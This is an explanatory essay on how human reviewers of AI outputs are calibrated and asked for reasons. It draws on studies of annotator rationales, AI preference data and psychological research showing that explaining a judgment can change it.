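Cooke's weights combine the experts' answers without requiring them to agree. Three other procedures let experts learn from one another before they settle on a final answer:

| Procedure | First step | How experts see one another's reasons | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone | A facilitator passes answers, and often reasons, between rounds without names | Usually the median of the last round |
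| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Each expert writes a private estimate | The group discusses the estimates openly with a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate | The experts see all the estimates without names, then discuss them | The average of new private estimates |

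Suppose three clinicians privately estimate the probability that the fever reply contains a serious error at 80%, 30% and 30%. The first explains that a two-year-old who is drinking less may become dehydrated well within three days, and the others raise their estimates. The discussion has spread relevant knowledge, but the final numbers would look the same if the others had raised their estimates because the first clinician was their head of department. Delphi reduces the risk of such deference by hiding names, but its written rounds make it harder to question a vague reason. IDEA allows discussion and still ends with private estimates, so it suits a record of individual judgment better than SHELF, which ends with a single agreed answer.

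Under any of these procedures, the developer should save the first private estimates with the final ones. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether three people noticed a problem independently or two of them followed the third.

### How well people know when an AI is wrong

Recent experiments have scored the confidence of people who judge AI answers, with less encouraging results than those from Canada. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions two AI advisers argued opposite sides, and in others a single adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the AI advice.

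People averaged a Brier score of 0.231 after hearing a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Writing 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the debate group did only slightly better than that and the single-adviser group did considerably worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

Researching an AI's answer for longer does not necessarily improve a reviewer's judgment of it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. After the research they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and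 colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A single probability at the end would not have shown this change, so it helps to record one before the reviewer sees the AI's answer and another afterwards.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants questioned a weaker model about its answers, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right more often when the model was wrong, but they had worse Brier scores. The other half mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, which gave them better Brier scores because the model was right on three questions out of four. An average Brier score can therefore favour people who trust the model too much, so a developer who pays reviewers to catch rare mistakes should also look separately at the cases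 where the model was wrong.

### Verdicts that never meet an outcome

Developers can make some seed questions themselves by planting errors in AI outputs, so that they already know the correct answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts checked the judge's outputs without knowing which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Reviewers who are good at finding planted errors may still miss the subtler mistakes that models make on their own.

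A second panel can judge real outputs, but its verdict may also be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from outside AI review. Fifteen practitioners predicted the results of 50 real A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by trying both on users. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when highly confident. A majority vote of all fifteen got 24 of the 50 right, because they tended to make the same mistakes. If a developer had used this panel's verdicts to score other practitioners, those who shared its mistakes would have looked well calibrated.

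The developer also has to choose replies for the second panel at random, including ones that reviewers passed. If only replies marked "unsafe" go to the panel, nobody finds out which unsafe replies the reviewers passed. Permission prompts have a similar problem. When a programmer refuses a command, it doesn't run, so nobody learns whether it would have done damage.

Mandel and Barnes could score only 39% of the judgments in the Canadian study, even though forecasting was part of the analysts' job. Of the 3,881 judgments in the reports, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the rest explained past events or depended on some condition. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for 1,943 of the forecasts, and the outcome was clear for 1,562 of those. A few more were then excluded for other reasons. In AI review, the share that can be scored is likely to be smaller unless the developer pays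 for second panels.

A probability also records how sure a reviewer was, but not why. Suppose one clinician writes 80% because the chatbot never asked how much the child was drinking, and another writes 80% because they dislike its cheerful tone. If the panel finds the three-day wait dangerous because the child might be dehydrated, both clinicians get the same good score of 0.04, although only one noticed the problem.

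## Asking for a reason with each label

If the two clinicians who wrote 80% had each added a line of explanation, an auditor could tell which one noticed a missing question and which one disliked the chatbot's tone. A rationale is a reason a reviewer records with a verdict. It usually takes one of two forms.

An excerpt is a passage that the reviewer highlights or copies from the item. A program can confirm that the passage occurs in the item and compare it with the passages other reviewers chose. A colleague can often check the verdict by reading a few lines instead of the whole item. But reviewers can't highlight something the item leaves out. The clinician could highlight the three-day wait in the fever reply, but not the question that the chatbot failed to ask.

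In free text, a reviewer can describe an omission, such as "Never asked how much she is drinking", or cite a guideline or something they know from practice. Free text is harder to check because somebody has to read and interpret it, and a reviewer in a hurry can just write "bad advice".

### Highlights that teach a classifier

For *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko collected excerpts to train software, not to audit people. A program that learns to classify film reviews as positive or negative is normally given only the text and the label, so it has to infer which of several hundred words justified the label. One author went through 1,800 reviews whose labels were already known and highlighted the phrases that supported them, between eight and nine per review on average. The annotation guidelines include "The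 romance was enchanting" as an example.

The classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to score a review, with high scores meaning positive. For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without that phrase and added a condition to the training:

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here w is the list of weights, x is the full review, v is the copy without the highlighted phrase, and μ is a minimum gap. A positive review should score at least μ higher with the phrase than without it, and a negative review at least μ lower. The classifier can break this rule, but training penalizes it for doing so. It thus learns that the highlighted words matter without having to ignore the rest.

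With 1,600 training reviews, adding highlights raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting half of the training reviews produced most of the gain (91.7%). A classifier that saw only the highlighted phrases did worse than one that saw only the remaining text. Excerpts therefore helped by marking parts of the full text but were a poor substitute for it, so a developer who stores them should keep the full item too.

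To measure how much time highlighting adds, Zaidan and colleagues timed four people, two of the authors and two paid students, with and without it. Three of them took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long when highlighting, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The four also differed in how much they marked, from 5 to 11 phrases per review. Depending on the pair, between 40% and 80% of one person's phrases overlapped with a phrase the other had marked.

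Two annotators sometimes highlighted the same words to support opposite labels. One called a review positive and highlighted a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Another called it negative and highlighted part of the same sentence. An excerpt shows where a reviewer was looking, but an auditor may still have to guess how the reviewer interpreted it.

### Crowd workers who had to quote the page

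Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked whether excerpts could also improve the verdicts. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches, using four grades from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The study used existing verdicts on these pages as gold labels. They came from assessors for TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations.

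Kutlu and colleagues compared three designs and collected five judgments per page for each, or 10,500 in all. In the standard design, workers gave only a grade. In the rationale design, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the two-stage design, one worker gave a grade and an excerpt, and four others saw both, then confirmed or changed the grade and explained why in their own words. The results below reduce the four grades to relevant or not relevant:

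| Design | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Accuracy with the fewest workers | Accuracy with five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 0.61 | 65% (one worker) | 84% |
| Grade and excerpt | 0.79 | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Grade, excerpt and review | 0.85 | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% |

One worker who gave an excerpt as the reason for a grade, together with one reviewer, was about as accurate as five workers who gave only grades. Giving an excerpt added little time, at least for people used to the task. Workers who completed 20 or more tasks eventually took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. These workers made up 8% of the workforce but supplied about half of the judgments.

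The reviewers' comments show how an excerpt helps the next person. For a search about dogs for adoption, one worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" but quoted a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and corrected the grade. On another page, the reviewer accepted the excerpt but lowered the grade slightly because the rescue organisation was in Australia and the searcher was probably American. Kutlu and colleagues report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none.

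The two-stage agreement of 0.85 needs some caution. All four reviewers of a page saw the same grade and excerpt, so they could agree with one another by following the first worker. The study also didn't test showing reviewers the first grade without an excerpt, so part of the improvement may come from having a verdict to check or having to write a comment, rather than from the excerpt.

Excerpts can also explain why reviewers disagree. In a pilot study by Kutlu and colleagues, the crowd workers agreed with one another and with one of the authors, but not with the gold labels. That author examined the labels closely but never found the cause of the disagreement, because the original assessors had left no reasons. The team replaced those labels with a different set for the main study.

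### Why experts may gain less

Kutlu and colleagues ignored the excerpts when they calculated the increase from 65% to 80%, so it came from the request for an excerpt alone. They attribute it to workers reading more carefully and being less tempted to cheat when they have to support a grade. A worker paid five cents a page can click a random grade in a second, but finding a plausible passage to support it takes about as much work as judging the page honestly.

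The low accuracy of the workers who gave just a grade supports this explanation. Since 54% of the pages were relevant, someone who marked every page "relevant" without reading it would have been right 54% of the time, only 11 points below those workers. Kutlu and colleagues had deliberately used no entry test and no hidden test questions, so the excerpt was the only safeguard against careless work. A developer who already screens reviewers has probably achieved some of the same gain.

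The two designs may also have attracted different workers. Both paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that workers who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided or abandoned that version. If the most hurried workers left, accuracy would rise even if those who stayed read no more carefully.

Earlier results with free text also suggest that deterrence matters. Chang and colleagues (2017), as reported by Kutlu and colleagues, found that asking for written justifications of image labels did not by itself make the labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify their answers, then reconsider them after seeing an opposing argument. Accuracy rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further. If explaining a verdict were enough to make people think harder, free text should have helped more. Workers may have realised that a copied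 passage is easier to check than a comment, although these studies used different tasks.

A psychiatrist who already reads every reply closely has less to gain from having to give reasons. The four people in Zaidan's timing study were closer to this position. They classified 92% to 97% of the film reviews correctly whether or not they had to highlight anything, so closer reading could have added little, but highlighting still made the work take roughly twice as long or more. That was an easy task for careful people, and there is no comparable test of specialists on hard cases. Asking experts for reasons may even make their judgments worse, since having to explain a judgment can change it. For experts, the main argument for recording reasons is that others can check the verdict later.

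Excerpts might help more where carelessness is the known problem, as it was for the paid testers who approved a plainly dangerous command. But an excerpt can't show that something is absent. One sentence about dog adoption proves that a page is relevant, but a worker who judges a page irrelevant has no such sentence to quote. Some of Kutlu and colleagues' workers instead quoted whatever the page was mainly about, and others wrote "N/A". A reviewer who judges a command or a chatbot's reply safe has the same difficulty, because no excerpt can show that the rest contains nothing dangerous.

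Asking for an excerpt only with the verdict "unsafe" would push tired reviewers towards passing replies. Kutlu and colleagues decided against the equivalent for their task because workers might choose whichever grade took less effort. Hasanain and colleagues (2020), whose work Kutlu and colleagues describe, instead gave assessors a short list of ready-made reasons for irrelevant pages, with a text box in case none fitted. A similar list for chatbot reviews could include "fails to ask for essential information", which would cover the fever reply.

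### When the odd reason out is the right one

Once a developer has several excerpts for the same item, it is tempting to discard the reviewer whose excerpt resembles nobody else's. Kutlu and colleagues tested a simple way to do this:

1. Compare every pair of excerpts for the same page and score how much text they share, from 0 to 1.
2. Take the highest score and round it down to the nearest tenth. If the closest pair scores 0.87, the threshold is 0.8.
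3. Keep only the judgments whose excerpt reaches the threshold with at least one other.
4. Take a majority vote among the judgments that remain.

This filter raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. The experiment first appeared in a 2016 conference paper, and the team later tried the same filter on a larger collection. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from about 25,000 judgments on 4,991 pages. This time, filtering lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 79.9% to 77.9%. With a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.9%.

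The two studies differed in their pages, topics and gold labels, and Kutlu and colleagues do not know why the results conflict. One possible reason is that similar excerpts can be a sign of haste. The filter was based on the assumption that workers would quickly look for a suitable passage and so choose similar ones near the top of the page. On a long page, several workers might quote the same opening lines while one reads on and finds the answer further down, and the filter would then remove the careful worker's label.

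The same could easily happen with the fever reply. Suppose four reviewers quote the sentence with the correct dose and pass the reply, while a fifth quotes "isn't really herself" and marks it unsafe. The fifth excerpt is an outlier, but it is the one the developer most needs to read. Using unusual reasons to choose items for a second look would be safer than deleting those reasons.

The gold labels in the 2018 study were also unreliable, which makes the filter's effect harder to judge. Two of the authors inspected 200 pages on which the crowd's majority had contradicted the official assessor. They agreed with the assessor on only 51.5%. They attributed 21.5% of the 200 official verdicts to plain error and another 20% to a different but defensible idea of relevance. In one such case, the assessor had rejected a page with the first four lines of a song because it did not have the complete lyrics.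 The authors could consult the crowd workers' excerpts, but they usually had to guess at the assessors' thinking.

Checking that each excerpt comes from the page being judged is a less risky use of the same data. A program found that 2,878 of the 25,000 judgments, or 11.5%, came with passages from some other page. The workers who submitted them had probably pasted in text without reading the page. This check removes people who did not do the task, without penalising anyone for noticing something unusual.

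### Written reasons in AI preference data

Some people who compare chatbot replies now give free-text reasons too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released what they believed was the first open, general-purpose set of preferences between AI replies with reasons written by humans. Three to five annotators compared each pair of replies, said whether one was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice. The 24,698 explanations that remained after processing average about four sentences.

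Many of the explanations are less informative than their length suggests. Only about half of the sentences that state the preference contain the word "because", and most of the others give no reason, though further sentences may supply one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to sort the explanations by what annotators mentioned. It classified 77.5% as mentioning helpfulness and 61.4% as mentioning correctness, but only 5.9% as mentioning qualities of style such as friendliness or persuasiveness.

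The researchers take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the annotators had just scored each reply for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so they may simply have repeated those terms. People also don't always know what influenced them. For example, annotators chose the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This may be because stronger models had written more of the second replies, but if the order did influence annotators, they were unlikely to give it as a reason.

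The processing also removed much of the disagreement. For each pair of replies, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, then dropped the pairs where even these were far apart or cancelled out. This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. The higher figure measures agreement among the remaining ratings and is little evidence of how well the annotators did. The researchers chose one representative explanation per pair from annotators who shared the overall preference, so a lone dissenter's reason could not be selected.

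They then tested whether the reasons helped to train an AI judge. The original model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers. Training it only to name the better reply raised the score to 90.0, while training it to write out the human explanation first raised it to 88.1. Adding reasons in this form therefore gave a slightly worse result than using labels alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that they had only about 6,600 comparisons and gave annotators little guidance on how to write, and that more structured reasons might lead to a different conclusion.

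Two years later, a team at Alibaba and Fudan University found that structured reasons did help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a successor dataset, HelpSteer3. They had GPT-5 split each written explanation into separate points and drop vague remarks. A model in training then compared two replies, listed its own reasons in order of importance and gave a verdict. Another model checked which of its reasons matched a human point, counting each point only once. The training reward was

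reward = verdict score × reason score

The verdict score is 1 if the model chose the same reply as the humans and 0 if it did not. The reason score, called average precision, is higher when the model finds more of the human points and puts them near the top of its list:

reason score = (sum of the precision at each match) / (number of human points)

Precision at a match is the share of the model's reasons, from the first through that match, that match a human point. Suppose reviewers faulted the fever reply on three points: the missing question, the three-day wait and the soothing tone. If the model's first and fourth reasons each match a different one of these points, it scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.50. If the matches are its third and fourth reasons instead, it scores (1/3 + 2/4) / 3 ≈ 0.28. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong, even if the reasons are good.

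Adding reasons to verdict-only training raised average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%, and from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model. The verdict score was still necessary, because when the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

The two projects differ in their data, base models and training methods, so we can't tell from their results what made the difference. A plausible explanation is that the 2024 model had to imitate the annotators' sentences, including phrases that had nothing to do with the choice, while the 2026 model could use any wording and was rewarded only for making the same points. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared human reasons with no reasons, so we don't know whether reasons written by another AI would have worked as well.

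Their model also learned something specific to the reviewers whose reasons it was trained on. Training raised the share of human points it recovered from 25% to 37% on general tasks, but only from 24% to 25% on creative writing, which a separate group of reviewers had judged. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share to 21% on general tasks and 17% on creative writing. Reasons from one group of reviewers may therefore keep an AI judge from getting worse on tasks judged by another group, without teaching it what that group notices.

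### The same verdict for different reasons

Agreement statistics count matching verdicts as a success even if one is a lucky guess. In the 2018 study, Kutlu and colleagues looked at 1,000 crowd judgments on the 200 disputed pages and agreed with about half of them, but 27.1% of these agreements appeared to be accidental. One sign was a correct grade submitted with an excerpt from the wrong page. The disputed pages were unusually difficult, so the share across the whole collection was probably lower.

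AI judges can be right by accident too. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called "Tips". Human reviewers preferred the second of two replies, mainly because the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models from 2025 also chose the second reply. o3 identified both faults in the first. The smaller o3-mini did not check whether the first reply kept to the limit, and its reasons were that the second used emojis and announced that it did. The two models would score the same on their verdicts alone, although o3-mini would probably accept a reply that announced the limit and then broke it.

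Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons conflict with a set of reference reasons. They report that the quality of an AI judge's reasons helps predict how well a model trained with that judge will turn out, even after accounting for the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. This is a practical argument for collecting reasons even when a developer cares only about the finished model.

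A reason that differs from the human reviewers' reasons can still be a good one. The best of the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the human points, but some of the shortfall may consist of valid observations that the reviewers had not made or had not bothered to write down. People do not fully match one another either. The film annotators' overlap was 40% to 80%, even though they only had to highlight some of the same words.

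Some differences between reviewers are stable habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each answer. Two annotators might both note that the sentences share many words. One would consider this enough to say that the second follows, while the other would answer "neither" because the second added something new.

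Chen and colleagues trained a program to tell which of the four had written a given answer and explanation, after removing as much of the sentences' content as they could. The program was right 57% of the time from a single answer, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 answers by the same person. It relied partly on how often each person chose each label and partly on how they wrote, such as how long their explanations were and how often they used words like "might". The result therefore doesn't show that the four applied different standards in every case.

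It does suggest that an auditor should be careful about inferring a reviewer's standard from one explanation. If a clinician objects once to a soothing tone, that may be due to the particular reply. If the same objection appears in 20 of the clinician's 50 explanations and almost never in a colleague's, the developer has found a difference in standards that might not show in their verdicts, since both may have marked the same replies unsafe. To make this comparison, the developer has to keep each explanation linked to its author and the full reply, rather than storing only the majority's verdict with one representative reason.

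## How explaining a judgment can change it

A clinician who has to explain why they called the fever reply unsafe may decide that it was safe after all. Psychologists call it reactivity when reporting on a judgment changes it. If this happens often, a developer who asks for reasons will collect verdicts that reviewers would not otherwise have given. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with faces, food, posters and puzzles, where explaining made some judgments worse and others better.

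### Describing a bank robber

In 1990 the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some viewers then described the robber, while others listed US states and capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. This effect became known as verbal overshadowing.

One explanation is that the viewers' clumsy descriptions distorted their memory of the face. Another is that describing the robber led them to think about one feature at a time, and to keep doing so at the line-up, although people usually recognise a face as a whole. Polanyi had made a similar claim when he wrote that focusing entirely on one detail destroys its meaning.

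Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, so a large group of laboratories tested it again with methods they had fixed in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) gives the results of two rounds:

| Order of events | Effect of describing the robber on the chance of picking him out |
|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute wait, line-up | 4 points lower |
| Video, 20-minute wait, description, line-up | 16 points lower |

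The version with the smaller effect came from an oversight. As Schooler explains in *Turning the Lens* (2014), people in the original experiment described the robber just before the line-up, but Schooler approved a plan that had them do it straight after the video. The team added the original order before analysing any results. The two versions differ both in how long people waited before describing the robber and in how soon afterwards they saw the line-up, so the results can't show which delay matters. If the harm comes from describing him just before the line-up, review forms could cause similar harm, because they often ask for a reason moments before the verdict.

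The effect was also narrower than in 1990. People who had described the robber were more likely to say that he was not in the line-up, but no more likely to pick the wrong man. Schooler adds that similar effects on solving puzzles, drawing analogies and remembering music or maps were easy to obtain at first but harder later. The effect is therefore well established for memory of faces, but less so for other judgments.

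### Experience without the words for it

Research on wine suggests that describing something can impair experienced people's judgment of it if they haven't learned how to talk about it. People who often drank red wine but had no formal training got worse at recognising a wine after describing its taste. Describing the wine had no significant effect on trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or on novices, who had little experience to disrupt.

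Regular drinkers may differ from novices in other ways, so the same researchers then ran an experiment with mushrooms in which they controlled the training. They divided 416 students into three groups. One group practised sorting photographs of mushrooms for about 40 minutes and learned after each attempt whether they were right. Another watched a 35-minute lecture about the parts of a mushroom, and the third had no training. Each student then saw a mushroom for ten seconds, spent three minutes either describing it or listing US states and cities, and tried to pick out a different picture of the same species from a set of six.

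Among students who had practised sorting, 27% of those who described the mushroom later found it, compared with 42% of those who listed places instead. Guessing would have succeeded about 17% of the time. Students who had heard the lecture also did worse after describing the mushroom, at 37% compared with 47%. The harm from describing did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.13), so the experiment did not establish that the type of training mattered.

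The researchers also analysed only the first of three trials. In earlier studies the harm had usually shrunk or reversed after the first trial, and here it turned into a slight benefit on the second. By then the students knew they would have to describe what they saw, so they may have looked at it differently. A reviewer who fills in the same form hundreds of times also knows what they will have to describe, so an effect that appears only on the first trial might have little influence on their work.

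A second experiment, with 235 students, gave the sorters more practice and pressed the lecture group to take notes. This time the effect of describing the mushroom differed significantly between the groups. Practised sorters again did worse after describing it. In the lecture group, 54% of those who described the mushroom found it, compared with 33% of those who wrote no description. This apparent benefit is hard to trust because it depends partly on the low score of those who wrote no description. Their counterparts in the first experiment scored 47%.

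A paediatrician has precise words for the signs of dehydration, so asking for an explanation probably does little harm to the judgment. The reviewer most like the untrained wine drinker is a crowd worker who has compared thousands of chatbot replies and can tell when one is evasive, but has never learned words for the signs of evasiveness.

### Giving reasons for a preference

Explaining can affect preferences as well as memories. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of the students who explained their preferences had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained tasters,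 compared with 0.55 for the other students.

In a second study by Wilson and Schooler, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, and so did those who rated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike than they are.

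The MIT Press Reader raises several doubts about the jam study, which has become famous as proof that people can think too much. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, which could mean they were trying to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their opinions, so they may have forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but that group was too small to be conclusive.

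*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) avoids some of these problems. In this later study, 43 students looked at five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, with the posters in front of them. The experimenter had told them that they would not have to hand in their answers, and later threw the sheets away. Then, with nobody watching, each student chose a poster to take home.

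Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. When a researcher telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, judging by how much they said they liked them and whether they had hung them up. Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste, so it matters that these students had chosen worse by their own standard.

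Wilson and colleagues suggest that people explain their preferences with reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. Someone may like a Monet without knowing why, then notice that a haystack is a dull subject and start to like the painting less. After a few weeks, the original preference returns. A clinician could similarly come to judge the fever reply more favorably because it is easier to praise the correct dose than to say what is wrong with telling the parent to wait.

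Of these experiments, the poster study is the most like comparing two chatbot replies, since people could see the options while they wrote their reasons and then chose one. But it was small, and all the participants were women at one university. Preferences between replies may also be less settled than preferences between posters. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who label AI outputs often construct their preferences on the spot from cues in the context. A request for reasons is one of those cues, so it may help create the preference being recorded.

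This doesn't mean that reviewers should avoid thinking. The MIT Press Reader describes a test with almost 400 participants in which distracting people from deliberating did not help them make better complex choices, contrary to what some psychologists have claimed.

### Tasks that suffer and tasks that gain

Whether explaining a judgment improves it seems to depend on the task. In one laboratory study, McMackin and Slovic (2000, *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*) found that thinking about reasons made people's judgments worse on a task that called for intuition and better on one that called for analysis.

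A single verdict on an AI output can require both step-by-step checking and an overall impression. In the fever reply, the clinician checks the medicine by comparing the dose with the child's age and weight, and writing out the steps may expose a mistake. Judging whether a worried parent would take the reply as permission to wait relies more on an overall impression. A form that asks for reasons could therefore improve the dose check but worsen the judgment of how a parent would read the reply.

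*When should I trust my gut?* (Dane, Rockmann and Pratt, 2012) compared intuition with analysis on tasks that people cannot easily break into parts, one about basketball and one about telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people with more expertise. The study did not test the effect of writing a justification, but it suggests that a form that pushes experts towards analysis could reduce their advantage.

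This seems to conflict with an earlier study that Wilson and colleagues describe, in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after giving reasons, but knowledgeable people did not. The results may differ because political knowledge consists largely of facts and arguments that people already express in words, while much of the skill of spotting a fake handbag is visual. If so, asking for reasons is less likely to harm the judgment of a reviewer who checks legal citations than that of one who judges whether a chatbot sounds manipulative, even if both are highly experienced.

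### Thinking aloud and explaining

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report their thoughts without changing them, provided that the instructions are right. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), they distinguish three levels of report. Applied to the fever reply, the levels might look like this (the clinician's words are invented):

| Level | What the clinician does | Example |
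|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | "Three days... she's drinking less..." |
| 2 | Puts a thought into words that was not in words before | "I'm picturing a floppy, sleepy child" |
| 3 | Selects certain thoughts, or works out something they had not attended to | "The reply is unsafe because it never asks how much she is drinking" |

Ericsson and Simon predict that a report will change people's thinking only if it requires information they would not otherwise have attended to. This usually happens at level 3. Asking drivers to mention every hazard makes them keep checking whether what they have noticed counts as one. Asking people for their motives is riskier, because they may have to infer motives they were never aware of. In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, Ericsson (2002) later used the same framework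 to discuss verbal overshadowing. Writing a full description of a face requires details that the writer may never have considered separately.

Strong evidence indicates that thinking aloud does not harm performance on average. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A more recent study, *Tell Us What You Really Think*, also found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a verbal test designed to tempt people into wrong answers.

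In the meta-analysis, describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance on average. The meta-analysis measured accuracy, while the posters had no correct answer, so this result need not contradict the jam and poster studies. If many of the tasks were puzzles that reward careful reasoning, the improvement would also fit McMackin and Slovic's result for analytical tasks. All forms of reporting tended to slow people down.

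An average effect near zero can result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students solve anagrams, complete visual patterns, add three three-digit numbers in their heads and choose between gambles. A typical choice was between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The first is worth $2.21 on average and the second $2.32, so the student should choose the second. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the additions by 14. It had no significant effect on the other two tasks.

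Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for trouble with addition, because speaking can interfere with remembering the digits, but it implied that speaking would not affect how students did on the gambles. It also suggested a risk for the visual patterns, but no effect appeared there. Russo and colleagues speculate that students were tempted to take shortcuts with the tedious multiplication and worked more carefully when an experimenter could hear them. They conclude that researchers can't tell in advance whether reporting will change how people do a task, and should always include a silent group for comparison.

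The size of the effects is uncertain. Each student did each task under only one condition, so for the gambles, six students who thought aloud were compared with six who worked in silence. Each did 45 problems, but a few unusually good or bad students could have influenced the result. Across all four tasks, thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy, which is consistent with the later meta-analysis.

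Most review forms ask for explanations, so the theory gives little reason to think that filling them in leaves the verdict unchanged. A developer could instead record clinicians thinking aloud as they read a reply. This would probably be less likely to change their verdict, but somebody would have to work out from half-finished sentences what they had objected to.

### When the output stays on the screen

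Unlike a witness, who can't look at the robber again, a reviewer can reread the fever reply. If verbal overshadowing happens because a poor description distorts the memory of a face, rereading should largely prevent it. The experiments with robbers and mushrooms are therefore weak evidence about ordinary reviews of text. They are more relevant when reviewers must rely on memory, for example after listening to a spoken conversation with a chatbot or watching an agent work for an hour.

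Rereading helps less if the harm comes from a change in how people look at something. A clinician who has searched the reply sentence by sentence for a fault may keep reading it that way and lose the overall impression that first caused concern. In the poster study, people could also still see what they were judging, yet giving reasons changed what they chose. The study is therefore better evidence for AI review than the more reliable result about robbers, although it measured taste and not the ability to find errors.

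Rereading also doesn't remove the benefits of explaining, such as the closer reading that probably made the crowd workers more accurate. Asking for reasons could therefore, on balance, help one group of reviewers and hurt another.

### Recording the verdict first

In the jam and poster studies, people gave their reasons before they rated or chose anything. A developer can reverse the order:

1. The reviewer reads the output and gives a verdict, which the software locks.
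2. The software asks for a reason.
3. The reviewer can then give a second verdict, which the software stores beside the first.

Suppose a clinician marks an AI's reply about a fever "unsafe", looks for the sentence that makes it unsafe, finds none and changes the verdict to "safe". If the form had asked for the reason first, the developer might have seen only "safe". With both verdicts on record, an engineer can ask another clinician to look at the reply. Explaining a verdict may also lead a reviewer to correct a mistake. For example, a reviewer might approve the advice in another reply, begin to explain why and notice that the dose is meant for an older child.

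The developer should therefore not assume that either verdict is better. If some outputs contain planted errors, the developer can check whether reviewers catch more errors of each kind in their first or second verdicts. The second verdict may be more accurate for calculations and the first for tone.

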